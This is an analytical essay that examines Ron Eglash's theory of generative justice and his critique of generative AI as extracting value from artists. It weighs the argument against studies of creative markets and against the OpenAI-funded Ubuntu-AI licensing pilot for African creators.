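# Ron Eglash's critique of generative AI as extraction of creators' value

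## Ron Eglash, generative justice and data colonialism

Generative AI models learn to produce text and images from very large collections of human work. Ron Eglash, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues with several co-authors that the companies behind these models take value from artists and communities and return too little. Michigan graduate student Micheal Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues applied this argument to African art and design in *Ubuntu-AI* (2023), an interim report on a project funded by OpenAI. They describe the problem as value extraction, which means taking what people, communities or ecosystems produce without returning enough for them to keep producing it.

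Eglash set out the theory behind this critique in 2016, before the AI models it now addresses existed, in two papers about farms, factories and open-source electronics. Several of the difficulties in the AI critique already appear in those papers.

Eglash is known for *African Fractals* (1999), a book about patterns that repeat at many scales in African architecture, textiles and hairstyles. Eglash (2021) explains in *Computing for generative justice* that African settlements with these patterns grew from the bottom up, as builders adapted to local needs. He and his colleagues turned the geometry of cornrow braiding and other crafts into teaching software, after interviewing artisans and asking their permission. Owners of local braiding shops then suggested a tool about the pH damage that commercial hair products cause, and one student went on to sell her own pH-neutral product. Later the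 group built an AI system that distinguishes handmade African cloth from factory copies. Eglash (2016) mentions in *An Introduction to Generative Justice* that before academia he soldered circuit boards for low pay and wrote chip-design software for high pay in Silicon Valley.

### How a model learns from scraped work

Developers gather much of their training data, the texts and images from which a model learns, by scraping, which means running programs that copy the contents of web pages. To train a text model, they feed it passages from the collection and have it assign a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the word that really came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for each word in the collection.

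Many image models learn by a method called diffusion. Software adds random noise to a captioned picture, the model estimates the noise, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a caption, and remove noise step by step to produce a new picture.

The finished model consists of parameters and contains no archive of pictures, although models sometimes reproduce a training item almost exactly. Each training photograph, such as one of a basket, shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts, so nobody can read directly from the parameters how much one basket maker's work contributed to a given output. This is a difficulty for a theory on which value ought to go back to its source.

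### From alienated labour to generative justice

Eglash starts from Karl Marx, who in manuscripts of 1844 described factory workers as alienated in four ways. Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2025), in *Computing for Community-Based Economies*, list these as separation from the product, from the practice of work, from one's own creative agency and from other workers. Eglash (2016), in *Of Marx and Makers*, contrasts Marx with Adam Smith. Smith measured a commodity's value by the labour one could get in exchange for it, which amounts to a price, while Marx looked at what it takes to make the commodity. By Smith's measure, the factory owner who sells the goods has simply earned the proceeds, but Marx's approach lets one ask whether the people who generated the value got enough back to keep generating it. Eglash applies this question to every other domain.

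Drawing on the chemist Justus von Liebig, Marx wrote in *Capital* that capitalist agriculture robs the land as well as the worker, because the nutrients in food and clothing leave the fields and do not come back. Eglash treats what the land loses as a second kind of value, ecological value. He adds a third kind, called expressive value in the 2016 papers and social value in the later ones. It includes speech, art, sexuality and spirituality, and in the later papers also trust and solidarity. The categories overlap, since an artist's drawing, for example, involves both labour and expression.

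In all three domains, value is alienated when it is separated from the people who made it, so that they no longer control it or benefit from it, and unalienated when it stays under their control. Eglash bases his principle of generative justice on this distinction. He defines it as three rights: "the universal right to generate unalienated value and directly participate in its benefits", the right of those who generate value to create their own conditions of production, and the right of their communities to maintain self-sustaining paths along which the value circulates. An illustrator whom a company pays well, but on terms that the company alone dictates, does not have generative justice by this definition, because she benefits from her work without controlling it.

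The definition allows giving things away. Eglash's main modern example is Arduino, an open-source circuit board whose design anyone may copy, change and sell, provided they credit Arduino and release their own version on the same terms. Free copying is compatible with generative justice when, as here, the copies add to the commons that the originals came from. Much of the later argument about AI depends on the difference between this kind of copying and taking from a commons to build something closed.

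### Iroquois farming against two other economies

The historical model for this is Iroquois (Haudenosaunee) farming around the time of the first European colonists. In each clan, a council of clan mothers ran agriculture. The clan mothers chose the members of the all-male tribal council and could recall them for decisions they thought biased. The tribal council in turn distributed land to the clans, and the clan mothers organised labour collectives so that every family's farm benefited from the full workforce and nobody had cause for envy.

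The plants formed a second loop. Bacteria on the roots of beans fixed nitrogen in the soil, which fed the corn. The corn gave the beans a stalk to climb, and the broad, spiny leaves of the squash reduced weeds, pests and evaporation. Most of the harvest went to the families in the labour collective, while crops from the common fields supplied public events. Eglash draws these flows as double lines to show that votes, labour and corn circulate in unalienated form.

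In Eglash's diagram of capitalism, single lines show value leaving two boxes marked labour and nature. The processes that renew labour and nature are hidden inside the boxes, including the unpaid care, mostly by women, that sustains the workforce. His diagram of state communism is similar. The state collects the value but returns chemical fertiliser to the land and mass-produced goods to the workers, which differ in kind from what it took. Eglash therefore puts generative justice on a separate axis from the one between capitalism and communism.

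Eglash's argument depends heavily on the Iroquois example, and it is not clear that the example can support it. The diagram has arrows but no quantities, so it cannot show that as much returned to the soil as left it. Iroquois towns moved every decade or two, and scholars long blamed exhausted fields and firewood, though the agronomist Jane Mt. Pleasant has disputed the claim about the fields. The Iroquois nations also took captives in war, and historians disagree about whether some captives lived as slaves. Eglash's claim that the Iroquois had achieved a classless society centuries before Marx theorised one goes well beyond the evidence he gives. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that farming, labour and politics supported one another in a working economy with no central collector of value.

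### Why not share the value out afterwards?

Eglash calls the rival approach distributive justice, which seeks fairness by collecting value centrally and sharing it out from above. Marx learned about the Iroquois from the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan and admired their equality, but he wanted the state to take over production. He saw no other way to redistribute wealth, and he thought traditional labour was too unproductive to lift people above subsistence.

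Eglash defends the productivity of Indigenous economies by pointing to their crops. Native American farmers turned a wild grass with a head the size of a little finger into corn, and the potato, the tomato and rubber also came from Indigenous economies. He uses the Soviet Union as his example of central redistribution, citing an estimate of 10 million deaths from Stalin-era economic policies, some 30 million people still in poverty at the end, and farms so dependent on artificial phosphorus that world consumption fell for a decade after 1990.

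Redistribution can even out incomes while the process that did the damage continues. A worker who later receives state payments still has the same dull, closely supervised job, just as adding phosphate to a field doesn't restore its lost organic matter.

That seems right, but the Soviet Union is a poor test of redistribution in general. It combined extraction with one-party rule, forced labour and censorship, and Eglash himself observes that the lack of free speech let environmental disasters go unchallenged. A democracy that taxes profits to fund schools or grants to artists is a different case, and Eglash hardly examines it in the 2016 papers. He mentions that inequality fell in Europe and the United States in the mid-twentieth century, but he attributes this to the Depression and the Second World War.

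Eglash also uses "distributive justice" much more narrowly than philosophers do. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes a tradition in which rights, power, opportunity and status all count as goods to distribute, so a distributive theory can also cover who controls production. John Rawls, the best-known theorist of distributive justice, preferred a "property-owning democracy", which spreads ownership widely from the start, to a welfare state that tops up incomes afterwards. His position is much closer to Eglash's than to Soviet planning.

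The later work by Robinson and colleagues softens the contrast by treating "bottom-up" as the direction in which value flows and leaving room for the state to supply legal structures. Others have proposed similar designs. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) proposes direct cooperative exchange through mutual credit. This would replace a chain in which companies extract data, the state taxes their profits, and individuals receive a payment, called a data dividend, for the use of their data.

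### The problem of measuring value

If extraction means returning too little, it would help to know how much is enough and in what unit. Agronomists measure soil nitrogen in kilograms and employers measure labour in hours or wages, but cultural standing has no obvious unit. Money is the usual way to compare unlike things, but Eglash distrusts it because a price hides where the value came from. One of the unanswered questions he lists is how to distinguish unalienated value without relying on romantic ideas of authenticity.

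Iris Marion Young's objection to distributive theories makes the difficulty worse. According to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Young held that respect and esteem are relational processes and that it is a mistake to treat them as divisible goods. Eglash would presumably agree, since he too sees value as relational. But if so, his arrows, which show social value moving from one place to another, are at best a loose picture.

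Robinson and colleagues define unalienated value recursively, as whatever makes just and sustainable value generation possible. They have in mind the self-renewing cycles of living things. This definition is circular as a criterion, because applying it requires already knowing which ways of generating value are just. The Center for Generative Justice's publication list includes two 2016 papers on metrics, one on graphing the value of diversity. *AI governance through fractal scaling* (Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues, 2024) calculates the fractal dimension of online discussions, but this describes how a conversation branches, not who gains from it.

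Perhaps the best available reading checks each domain separately for damage to the source, instead of computing a single total. Eglash names poverty, pollution and human rights violations as the signs of extraction in labour, nature and expression respectively. This reading avoids having to measure nitrogen and dignity in the same unit, but it runs into trouble when the domains lead to different conclusions. Eglash quotes an assembly technician at SparkFun, an American maker of Arduino boards, who says of the work there, "I love it so much". If a job like that paid badly, the theory could not be used to decide whether the employer was extracting value, because it has no exchange rate between pay and satisfaction.

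A second problem bears more directly on AI. A painter may go on painting after a company has copied everything she posted online, so if extraction means exhausting the source, the copying is not extraction. The complaint must then be that she has lost control of her work and any share in the benefits, which Eglash's definition does cover. But then the comparisons with overfished seas and depleted soil support the complaint much less than they appear to.

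### Repair as restored capacity

In *Computational reparations as generative justice* (2024), Eglash, Kwame Porter Robinson and colleagues conclude that if extraction damages people's capacity to produce, repair should restore that capacity. They begin with the Latin roots of "reparations", *re* (again) and *parere* (to bring forth or produce), and read the word as making something generative again. Their argument does not depend on this etymology, which does not establish what anyone deserves.

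Eglash, Robinson and colleagues want reparations to help producers control their own production, to protect what they make from further extraction, and to keep the value circulating among the people and ecosystems that created it. If a neighbourhood has lost its farms, its textile workshops and the trade between them, a payment alone replaces some of the lost income, but residents have to spend it with suppliers elsewhere, and the neighbourhood is soon back where it was. The researchers have tried their approach mainly in Detroit, where they introduced digital fabrication, sensors and AI to Black-owned urban farms, textile businesses and hair salons. The work began small, and Eglash, Bennett and colleagues (2022) report in *Race, Gender and Class Equity in the Future of Work* that they engaged 15 artisans in the first year.

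The argument is strongest against small payments that leave ownership unchanged. It claims only that simply transferring money is not enough, and money does buy land, looms and legal advice. A large payment might well restore more capacity than a laser cutter chosen by a university. It would also leave the decision to the recipients, as the second part of Eglash's definition seems to require.

### Data colonialism, and what Eglash borrowed

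The talk of reparations and decolonial economies invites comparison with data colonialism, the thesis that the mass taking of data from human life continues the colonial taking of land, resources and labour. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises A. Mejias set it out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). In their account, companies first arrange for ordinary social life to pass through platforms that record it. They then treat the record as a raw material, free to whoever can collect it, much as colonial powers treated inhabited land as empty. Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that users accept unread with the *Requerimiento*, the demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. The colonised now include users in rich countries, and the colonisers include Chinese companies as well as American ones.

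An obvious objection is that colonisers killed, enslaved and expelled people, whereas a phone user taps "accept". Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had already argued, in "Decolonization is not a metaphor" (2012), that decolonisation means the return of Indigenous land and life, and that the word loses its force when people stretch it to cover other causes. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the function of the two processes, and that both dispossess people of resources from which others profit. They accept that the scale, intensity and violence differ, but hold that dispossession has always had more than one means. The reply is consistent, but it weakens the thesis. If function is all that matters, the enclosure of English common land was colonial too, and it becomes hard to explain why Africans should have a stronger complaint than anyone else.

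Nayebare and colleagues do offer an explanation, which rests on Africans' particular history and does not depend on the analogy. They say that Africans are due reparations for past colonial injustice, and that continuing economic domination leaves African creators especially exposed to what they call the AI double bind, the choice between giving up their work without pay and becoming invisible in AI outputs. Similar language is also common in African policy work. For example, Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) warns against open-source AI becoming a vehicle for "digital colonialism".

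There is no sign that Eglash drew on Couldry and Mejias. His two 2016 papers came out three years before their book *The Costs of Connection*. Eglash's 2021 essay, the 2023 Ubuntu-AI report, the 2024 paper on fractal scaling and the 2025 paper by Robinson and colleagues do not cite them. When Robinson and colleagues write about the "colonization of our social networks", they cite Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of surveillance capitalism, among others. The two theories have been similar since 2016, when Eglash noted that value taken out of Indigenous farming, including knowledge of how to use plants, became available for colonialism to exploit.

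Nayebare and colleagues do borrow the idea of applying ubuntu to AI, and they say so, crediting Sabelo Mhlambi, Abeba Birhane and earlier work by Robinson's group. Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea that a person exists through relations with others, often summarised as "I am because we are". Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) criticises the Western habit of grounding personhood in individual reason and offers ubuntu as a basis for governing AI. Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021) argues for starting with the people whom algorithms harm most, and with their relations with others, before looking for technical fixes. The 2024 fractal paper cites Mhlambi again, but not Birhane.

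Nayebare and colleagues connect ubuntu to the older theory by defining "relational" as the opposite of "alienated". This overlooks the fact that relatives can exploit one another through their family ties, for example by expecting unpaid work in a family shop.

Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues also differ from Couldry and Mejias in subject matter. They write about finished works and insist that art and designs are not merely data, whereas Couldry and Mejias write mostly about the traces people leave in daily life. A person whose phone logs every movement may just want the logging to stop, but a weaver with cloth to sell may want to be in the training data, on terms the weaver helped set.

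## How generative AI extracts value from artists, in Eglash's account

Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*, state their case against generative AI in little more than a page, before turning to the platform they built. They do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. AI companies take the work of artists and designers as training data without permission or payment.
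2. The benefit goes to the companies, and little or none of it returns to the people who made the work.
3. A source that gives up value and gets too little back loses its ability to keep producing.
4. Artists cannot protect themselves by refusing, because work that is missing from the training data will also be missing from AI outputs.

Eglash concludes that generative AI extracts value from artists, and that a just system would return value to them and let them control how AI uses their work.

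The claim about permission is plainly true of the large scraped collections. The non-profit LAION built its LAION-5B dataset by extracting 5.86 billion image links and their descriptions from web pages. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) points out that millions of those images are under copyright. The claim is less true of newer arrangements. Eglash and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had signed licensing agreements with Shutterstock and the Associated Press, although a fee paid to an archive may never reach the photographer. The claim about who benefits is too strong, because users benefit too, and some of them are artists.

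The argument depends mostly on the claim that extraction destroys the ability to produce. Nayebare and colleagues support it with examples of forests that cannot grow back after clear-cutting, workers exhausted by dull, badly paid tasks, and communities whose civic life suffers when social media harvests their attention. None of these examples is about artists. They write that AI threatens to make extraction worse in all three domains, and they include artists under communities, where they discuss what they call AI's "media acquisition".

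Their example of extraction from nature is AI's carbon footprint. Their example for labour is the people whom companies hire to write prompts and score a model's answers, so that the model can be trained to give answers that score highly. They describe this work as low-paid, stressful and sometimes psychologically harmful because of the content. They give no figures for emissions or wages. Neither complaint supports the one about art, because a company that paid every artist in its training data would still use the same electricity and could still underpay its scorers. The scoring work fits their theory better than the art does, since its value comes from workers whom the job wears out.

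### The AI double bind

Nayebare and colleagues use the AI double bind to explain why artists don't simply refuse. They argue that AI is becoming a global portal to knowledge, and they call the threat of exclusion from it "a form of blackmail".

A single artist has almost no bargaining power because artworks are valuable to a company only in bulk. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, which contains roughly 1.2 billion images. If an illustrator with 200 pictures in the dataset withdrew them, it would shrink by about one part in six million.

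*Writer's illustration of the double bind. The scores are invented, and a higher score is better for the artist.*

| | Most other artists give their work | Most other artists refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **She gives her work** | 1: unpaid, but visible among many others | 4: unpaid, but has the outputs in her field almost to herself |
| **She refuses** | 0: the model barely changes and she is invisible | 3: the company lacks material and has to pay for licences |

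Each artist scores one point more by giving her work away, whatever the others do. So they all do so and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if they had all refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the scores. The 3 rests on the assumption that a company facing a boycott would have to pay the artists, but Eglash and colleagues observe that AI companies are now rich enough to buy whole image archives. Artists who hold out have better prospects in a narrow field. If only a few hundred people weave a certain cloth, a company can't easily replace them, though it may be able to use museum photographs of older pieces.

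The 1 rests on the assumption that being in the training data makes an artist visible, which is doubtful for an individual. A user who asks an image generator for a Zulu basket gets a picture of a basket, with no mention of a basket maker. Models that describe images are also poor at naming makers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, showed nine of them photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and asked for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator. Depending on the model, the answer for creator was acceptable for 27 to 42 percent of objects, even though "unknown" counted as correct where the museum had no name. No model got all five details right for more than 8 percent of objects. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, so the strongest ones may do better.

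If inclusion in training data brings an artist no visibility, she gains nothing by giving her work away and so faces no dilemma. Inclusion can help a model depict her tradition properly. That benefits her community, and perhaps indirectly its artists, but it is different from bringing customers to an individual artist.

Search tools also make it easier for artists to be found through AI without letting it train on their work. Many chatbots now look up web pages while they answer and link to them, which they can do without having been trained on those pages. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training and search, so a potter with a website can block the first and allow the second. Nayebare and colleagues wanted something similar in 2023, when they asked contributors for questions that could lead an AI user to the contributors' work, such as which plants make the dyes for adinkra, a Ghanaian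 stamped cloth. A tool that searches and links seems better suited to this than a model relying only on its training.

But the search tool has to find the potter's site and rank it highly, and a user who reads the summary may never click the link. Her block also has no effect on copies of her pictures in online shops or museum catalogues. Image generators usually show no links. The bind is therefore weaker for someone who sells finished objects from a web page, but much the same for a community that wants image generators to show its art accurately.

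### Why Africa?

Nayebare and colleagues chose African art and design because of reparations and greater exposure to the double bind. The case for reparations does not establish who owes what. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and did not colonise anyone, so its share of the debt would have to rest on something else, such as profits from a world economy that colonialism shaped. Nayebare and colleagues do not make that argument.

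The second reason is empirical, and it weakens the charge of extraction. If African work is scarce in the training data, companies have taken less of it. Scarcity and extraction can still both be real problems, because museums and tourists have photographed African cloth and carving for generations. Companies may have trained a model on those photographs without including anything about the people who weave and carve today.

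Their evidence of exclusion comes from a single test. They asked an AI-driven website for examples of questions about African art, and nearly all the examples concerned Africa's relevance to Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso and what the primitivist movement was.

This proves very little. Nayebare and colleagues do not name the site, give the exact wording of their request or say whether they repeated it, which matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request for sample questions also tests what people are likely to ask rather than what the model knows about Yoruba carving. They also did not try another tradition for comparison, and the same site might have answered a request about Japanese prints with questions about Van Gogh.

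### Newer measurements of African art and culture

Researchers have since tested AI models on African culture more carefully, though usually on culture in general rather than art alone. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025) had five open image generators depict scenes from China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, including dance, painting and sculpture as well as food, clothing and wildlife. They then ran the prompts without naming a country, grouped all the images by visual similarity and compared how each country's images were spread across the groups. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread, the images with no named country scored 0.89 against the American ones, the closest match of all. Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.86 against each other. The errors included wildlife stereotypes for Kenya and safari scenes for Nigeria.

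When Seo and colleagues asked editing models to adapt an image to a given country over five rounds, reviewers from that country rated the results lower and lower. A standard automatic score stayed flat or rose, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

Smaller studies give examples of these errors. In *CuRe* (2025), one reviewer complained that an image of the Nigerian musician Femi Kuti showed somebody else with a microphone, and another thought the jollof rice looked like orange-tinted orzo pasta. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants compared images of children using technology with images of African children and then of children in a Congolese village, and one concluded, "So all of this negative image is in correlation to us."

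The best numbers on models' knowledge about Africa come from *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers of 15 languages in 12 African countries wrote about 7,500 questions and answers about culturally relevant images. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 78 percent right in English when it could choose among four answers, but only 38 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. It scored 94 percent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English, so language alone doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and current models may well do better.

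There is less evidence on art itself. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models on art criticism across six traditions and found consistently higher scores for Western art. Jiang and colleagues used museum objects from the Americas, Europe, East Asia and the ancient Mediterranean, with no category for sub-Saharan Africa. The low scores in their study also suggest that these models are weak at attribution in general, and not necessarily worse with African art than with other art.

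The most direct evidence of exclusion comes from how training images are selected. Developers often use software to filter out images they consider poor. Taylor and colleagues audited a popular filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images for beauty. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum. None of the 6,191 images in the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or more, compared with 483 of the 2,289 European paintings. The filter was trained mainly on ratings by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

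The filter gives low scores to photographs of objects in general, including European ones. Only 12 of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6, and that department's median score was 4.72, compared with 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The large LAION-Aesthetics collection included images scoring above 4.5, so most of the African, American and Oceanian images would have qualified. But the filter would have excluded them from the smaller collection of about 625,000 images scoring 6.5 or more, which researchers often use to refine image generators.

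That small collection draws heavily on websites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and Redbubble. The two halves of the double bind can therefore affect different people. An illustrator on DeviantArt is likely to have her work taken, while a Ghanaian carver could offer photographs of his work for free and still be left out.

### Copying leaves the artist with the work

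In 2024, Eglash and colleagues responded to the objection that an artist whose pictures a company copies can keep producing, unlike a clear-cut forest. Drawing on the legal scholar David Opderbeck, they argued that courts had tolerated some kinds of copying because these didn't affect the artist's sales, whereas AI can "encroach upon market niches" of the artists whose work it learned from. They said such financial harms clearly exist, but offered no data.

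The reply attributes the harm to the competition that follows the copying instead of to the copying itself, which weakens the link to extraction. A model's images compete with an illustrator's work whether or not her pictures were in the training data, and images from a model trained only on licensed archives might compete with it just as much. To show that a company extracted value from her, one would have to show that she lost income and that the model's use of her work, or work like hers, contributed to the loss.

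Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, come closest to showing both. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned 11 percent of the revenue. Yet their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026.

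Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each book's revenue over the same period, from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived last and was least used. They also looked for rare phrases, which occur in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Among the top sellers, books with substantial AI text contained more of these phrases than books without, and those with the most rare phrases tended to earn the most.

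This pattern is consistent with models using existing books to compete with their authors, but the study is observational. Tastes may have changed, or more human authors may have entered the crowded genres. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell. The rare phrases don't show that the models had absorbed the language of the particular authors who lost sales.

In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the economist Makridis finds little evidence so far in national statistics that generative AI has broadly reduced the earnings of American artists. Makridis compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, before and after late 2022. The data, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), run from 2017 to 2024 and include the self-employed. However, they stop before the newest models, and exposure to language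 models is a poor measure of how image generators affect illustrators. Averages for a whole occupation can also hide large losses in one kind of commission.

Studies of particular markets do find losses, though not always of income. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Among established creators who did not adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators posted significantly less and their posts received fewer bookmarks. The effect was smaller for comic artists, because comics need a consistent style across pictures, which was hard to produce with AI. Fewer bookmarks suggest lost attention, but some illustrators may have posted less to keep their work away from scrapers.

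*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes earlier research finding that generative AI reduced postings for image-creation jobs on freelance platforms by 17 percent, and that even highly rated artists lost work and earnings. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey of 378 verified professionals, respondents reported fewer job opportunities and more stress. Most of them strongly opposed using generative AI, which may have influenced their answers, but the drop in job postings makes those answers hard to dismiss.

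Buyers, meanwhile, can gain from the same competition. Samuel Goldberg and a colleague, Lam, studied a marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that AI-generated images were bad for the human creators there but gave buyers more variety and higher quality. Generative justice gives no way to weigh the creators' losses against the buyers' gains.

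None of these studies measures what African artists earn. The closest evidence from the Global South is *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who find work through online platforms. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that once clients have the same tools, clients base prices on the shorter working time, so freelancers keep little of the gain. The study reports the expectations and experiences of a small group and does not measure changes in their income.

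The findings probably apply best to African illustrators and designers who sell digital work to foreign clients, since they compete in the same markets as the freelancers in these studies. A weaver who sells cloth at a market in Kumasi competes mainly with factory-printed cloth, so an image generator would hurt her mostly by making it cheaper for factories to design imitations.

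## The Ubuntu-AI pilot as a test of returning value

In spring 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for pilots in which members of the public would deliberate on how AI should behave. It asked for methods that would work online with at least 500 people, then chose ten teams and gave each $100,000. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed all ten projects and interviewed people from several teams. Most teams collected statements from participants, had them vote, and looked for principles they agreed on.

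Eglash recalls in an article by the University of Michigan's Stamps School of Art and Design that OpenAI had asked for deliberation on AI policy, such as which questions an AI should refuse. He and Audrey Bennett, a professor of art and design at Michigan, wanted to democratise AI's economics instead. Their team proposed this, and he credits OpenAI with agreeing. Nayebare, who comes from Uganda, then coded Ubuntu-AI, an online platform on which African creators register work and can license it, including for AI training.

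So OpenAI, a company the critique applies to, paid for the proposed remedy. There is little sign that the money softened the critique. In their report to OpenAI, Nayebare and colleagues made their full case against AI companies and called the work of writing and scoring prompts "notoriously exploitative". The teams that Moats and Ganguly interviewed said OpenAI did not try to steer them. Many also had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, which were not binding. Moats and Ganguly raise the possibility of "participation washing", in which a company holds narrow consultations to stave off regulation. OpenAI had cited a paper on this risk in its call.

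Taking OpenAI's money is consistent with the theory. Robinson and colleagues accept that almost any generative project today will depend on extraction somewhere. Arduino, for example, needs chips from an industry associated with pollution and exploited labour. They think such projects can still do good. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but the grant still limits what the pilot can test. OpenAI gave it to fund research, so it can't show whether AI companies would pay artists for their work.

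### One basket's route through the platform

A basket maker in Uganda might belong to a craft association that keeps a list of its genuine members and sends her an invitation to register. The team works through non-governmental organisations (NGOs) like this association partly because checking individual applicants would overwhelm it. The arrangement makes false registrations harder, but an equally skilled weaver who belongs to no association may never get an invitation.

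The basket maker uploads a photograph of a basket and describes how she made it and what it is for. Anyone can see the picture and click through to the site where she sells her work, which is probably the association's. An established artist might link to a gallery instead. Viewers can use a contact form to ask for other things, such as a high-resolution picture for a book, a live weaving demonstration or a licence to use the image with AI, and they negotiate the price with her.

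The team discusses neural style transfer more than any other use of AI. This method redraws one image in the style of another. In the original version, software passes both pictures through a neural network that has learned to recognise objects. It records where things are in the first picture and which colours and textures tend to occur together in the second, then adjusts a new image until it matches both records. An architect could combine a drawing of a tower with the photograph of the basket, and pay the basket maker for the licence.

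The architect has to supply the basket picture, so there is no doubt whose work the style came from. This avoids the problem of tracing one basket through the billions of parameters of a large model, but the problem returns if an AI company licenses the whole archive and trains a large model on it. The method also has uncredited sources, since the network commonly used for it was trained on more than a million photographs gathered from the web.

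The method also does not force anyone to pay. The architect could save the basket picture from the public page, then run the software on it at home or upload the picture to a general image generator. Licence income therefore depends on customers who want to pay the artist or who worry about the law.

The university's article describes one trial. The researchers used a licensed artwork from the platform and a photograph of a project partner in Detroit to produce a portrait of him in the artist's style, which was based on traditional Ethiopian art. The researchers themselves were the customers, and the article gives no price.

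The trial also raises the question of who should be paid for a licence. Many generations of painters developed the Ethiopian tradition, but the licence is with one artist. Eglash's definition of generative justice gives rights to communities as well as individuals, so one might expect part of the fee to go to others who keep the tradition alive. The team doesn't describe any arrangement for this, though an NGO could presumably make one.

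### Questions written by the artists

Nayebare and colleagues planned to use contributors' questions to test a language model built from the platform's material. For example, the basket maker might ask which plants Ugandan weavers use, then check whether the answer is right and mentions her association. Unlike the poorly paid workers who usually write such prompts, she has her own reason to do it well, because a good answer may bring her customers.

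However, she wants to be found, which isn't quite the same as wanting accuracy. Nayebare and colleagues expect that some contributors may add irrelevant or false material, and call this "a good problem to have", since they would rather correct it with the contributors than put them under surveillance. They compare their approach to Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia requires outside sources and discourages people from writing about themselves, while Ubuntu-AI asks artists to write about themselves. The team lets contributors decide later whether they want rules on verification.

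The questions may be more useful for testing other companies' models. Native speakers wrote the cultural questions for Afri-MCQA, and working artists could write a similar test about art. Neither the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper on fractal scaling contains results from a model trained or tested on the platform's material.

### Forty prizes or four hundred payments?

Nayebare and colleagues think that paying each artist a data dividend, the obvious way to return value, has never worked well because each person's share is tiny. In their example, a $40,000 fund split among 40,000 contributors would give each person $1, which wouldn't cover the cost of sending it. In the 2024 paper, Eglash and colleagues add that researchers have found data dividends to be meagre and open to manipulation.

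The team therefore chose a lottery. It set aside $40,000 of the OpenAI grant to pay $1,000 to an "artist of the week" for 40 weeks. Any AI company that wanted the whole archive would also have to pay into the fund. With 40,000 contributors and no repeat winners, each artist would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The average payment would still be $1, but the lottery would need only 40 transfers, and each winner would get enough to buy equipment or materials.

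The university's article later put the number of contributors at 400, in Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. If the team had divided the $40,000 equally among them, each would have received $100, which is well worth the cost of a transfer. The planned lottery would have left 360 of them with nothing. The team's argument was sound for the number in its example, but it doesn't justify a lottery at the scale the platform is known to have reached. Some artists might still prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a certain $100, but they could have voted on which method to use.

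Nayebare and colleagues present the lottery as an Indigenous tradition applied to a modern problem, because people often practise ubuntu by pooling resources. They cite research on community savings groups. In a rotating savings group, members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. They may draw lots for the order, but everyone gets a turn, whereas the lottery has only 40 winners. The team concedes that a lottery sounds "depersonalized and individualized" and planned to let groups combine their tickets and share any prize, which would bring it closer to the tradition.

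### What came back to the artists

The web version of the report has the same date as the PDF but is evidently later, since it describes newer work. Nayebare and colleagues don't mention the lottery in it. They write that they used the grant to pay artists for taking part, and that "over $40,000 has been distributed to the artisans". They don't say whether the money went to weekly winners, was split equally among everyone or was distributed to contributors in some other way. They also leave out the requirement that AI companies pay into a fund, although the 2024 paper keeps a version of it in which companies must license the bulk data and all net profit goes to the artists.

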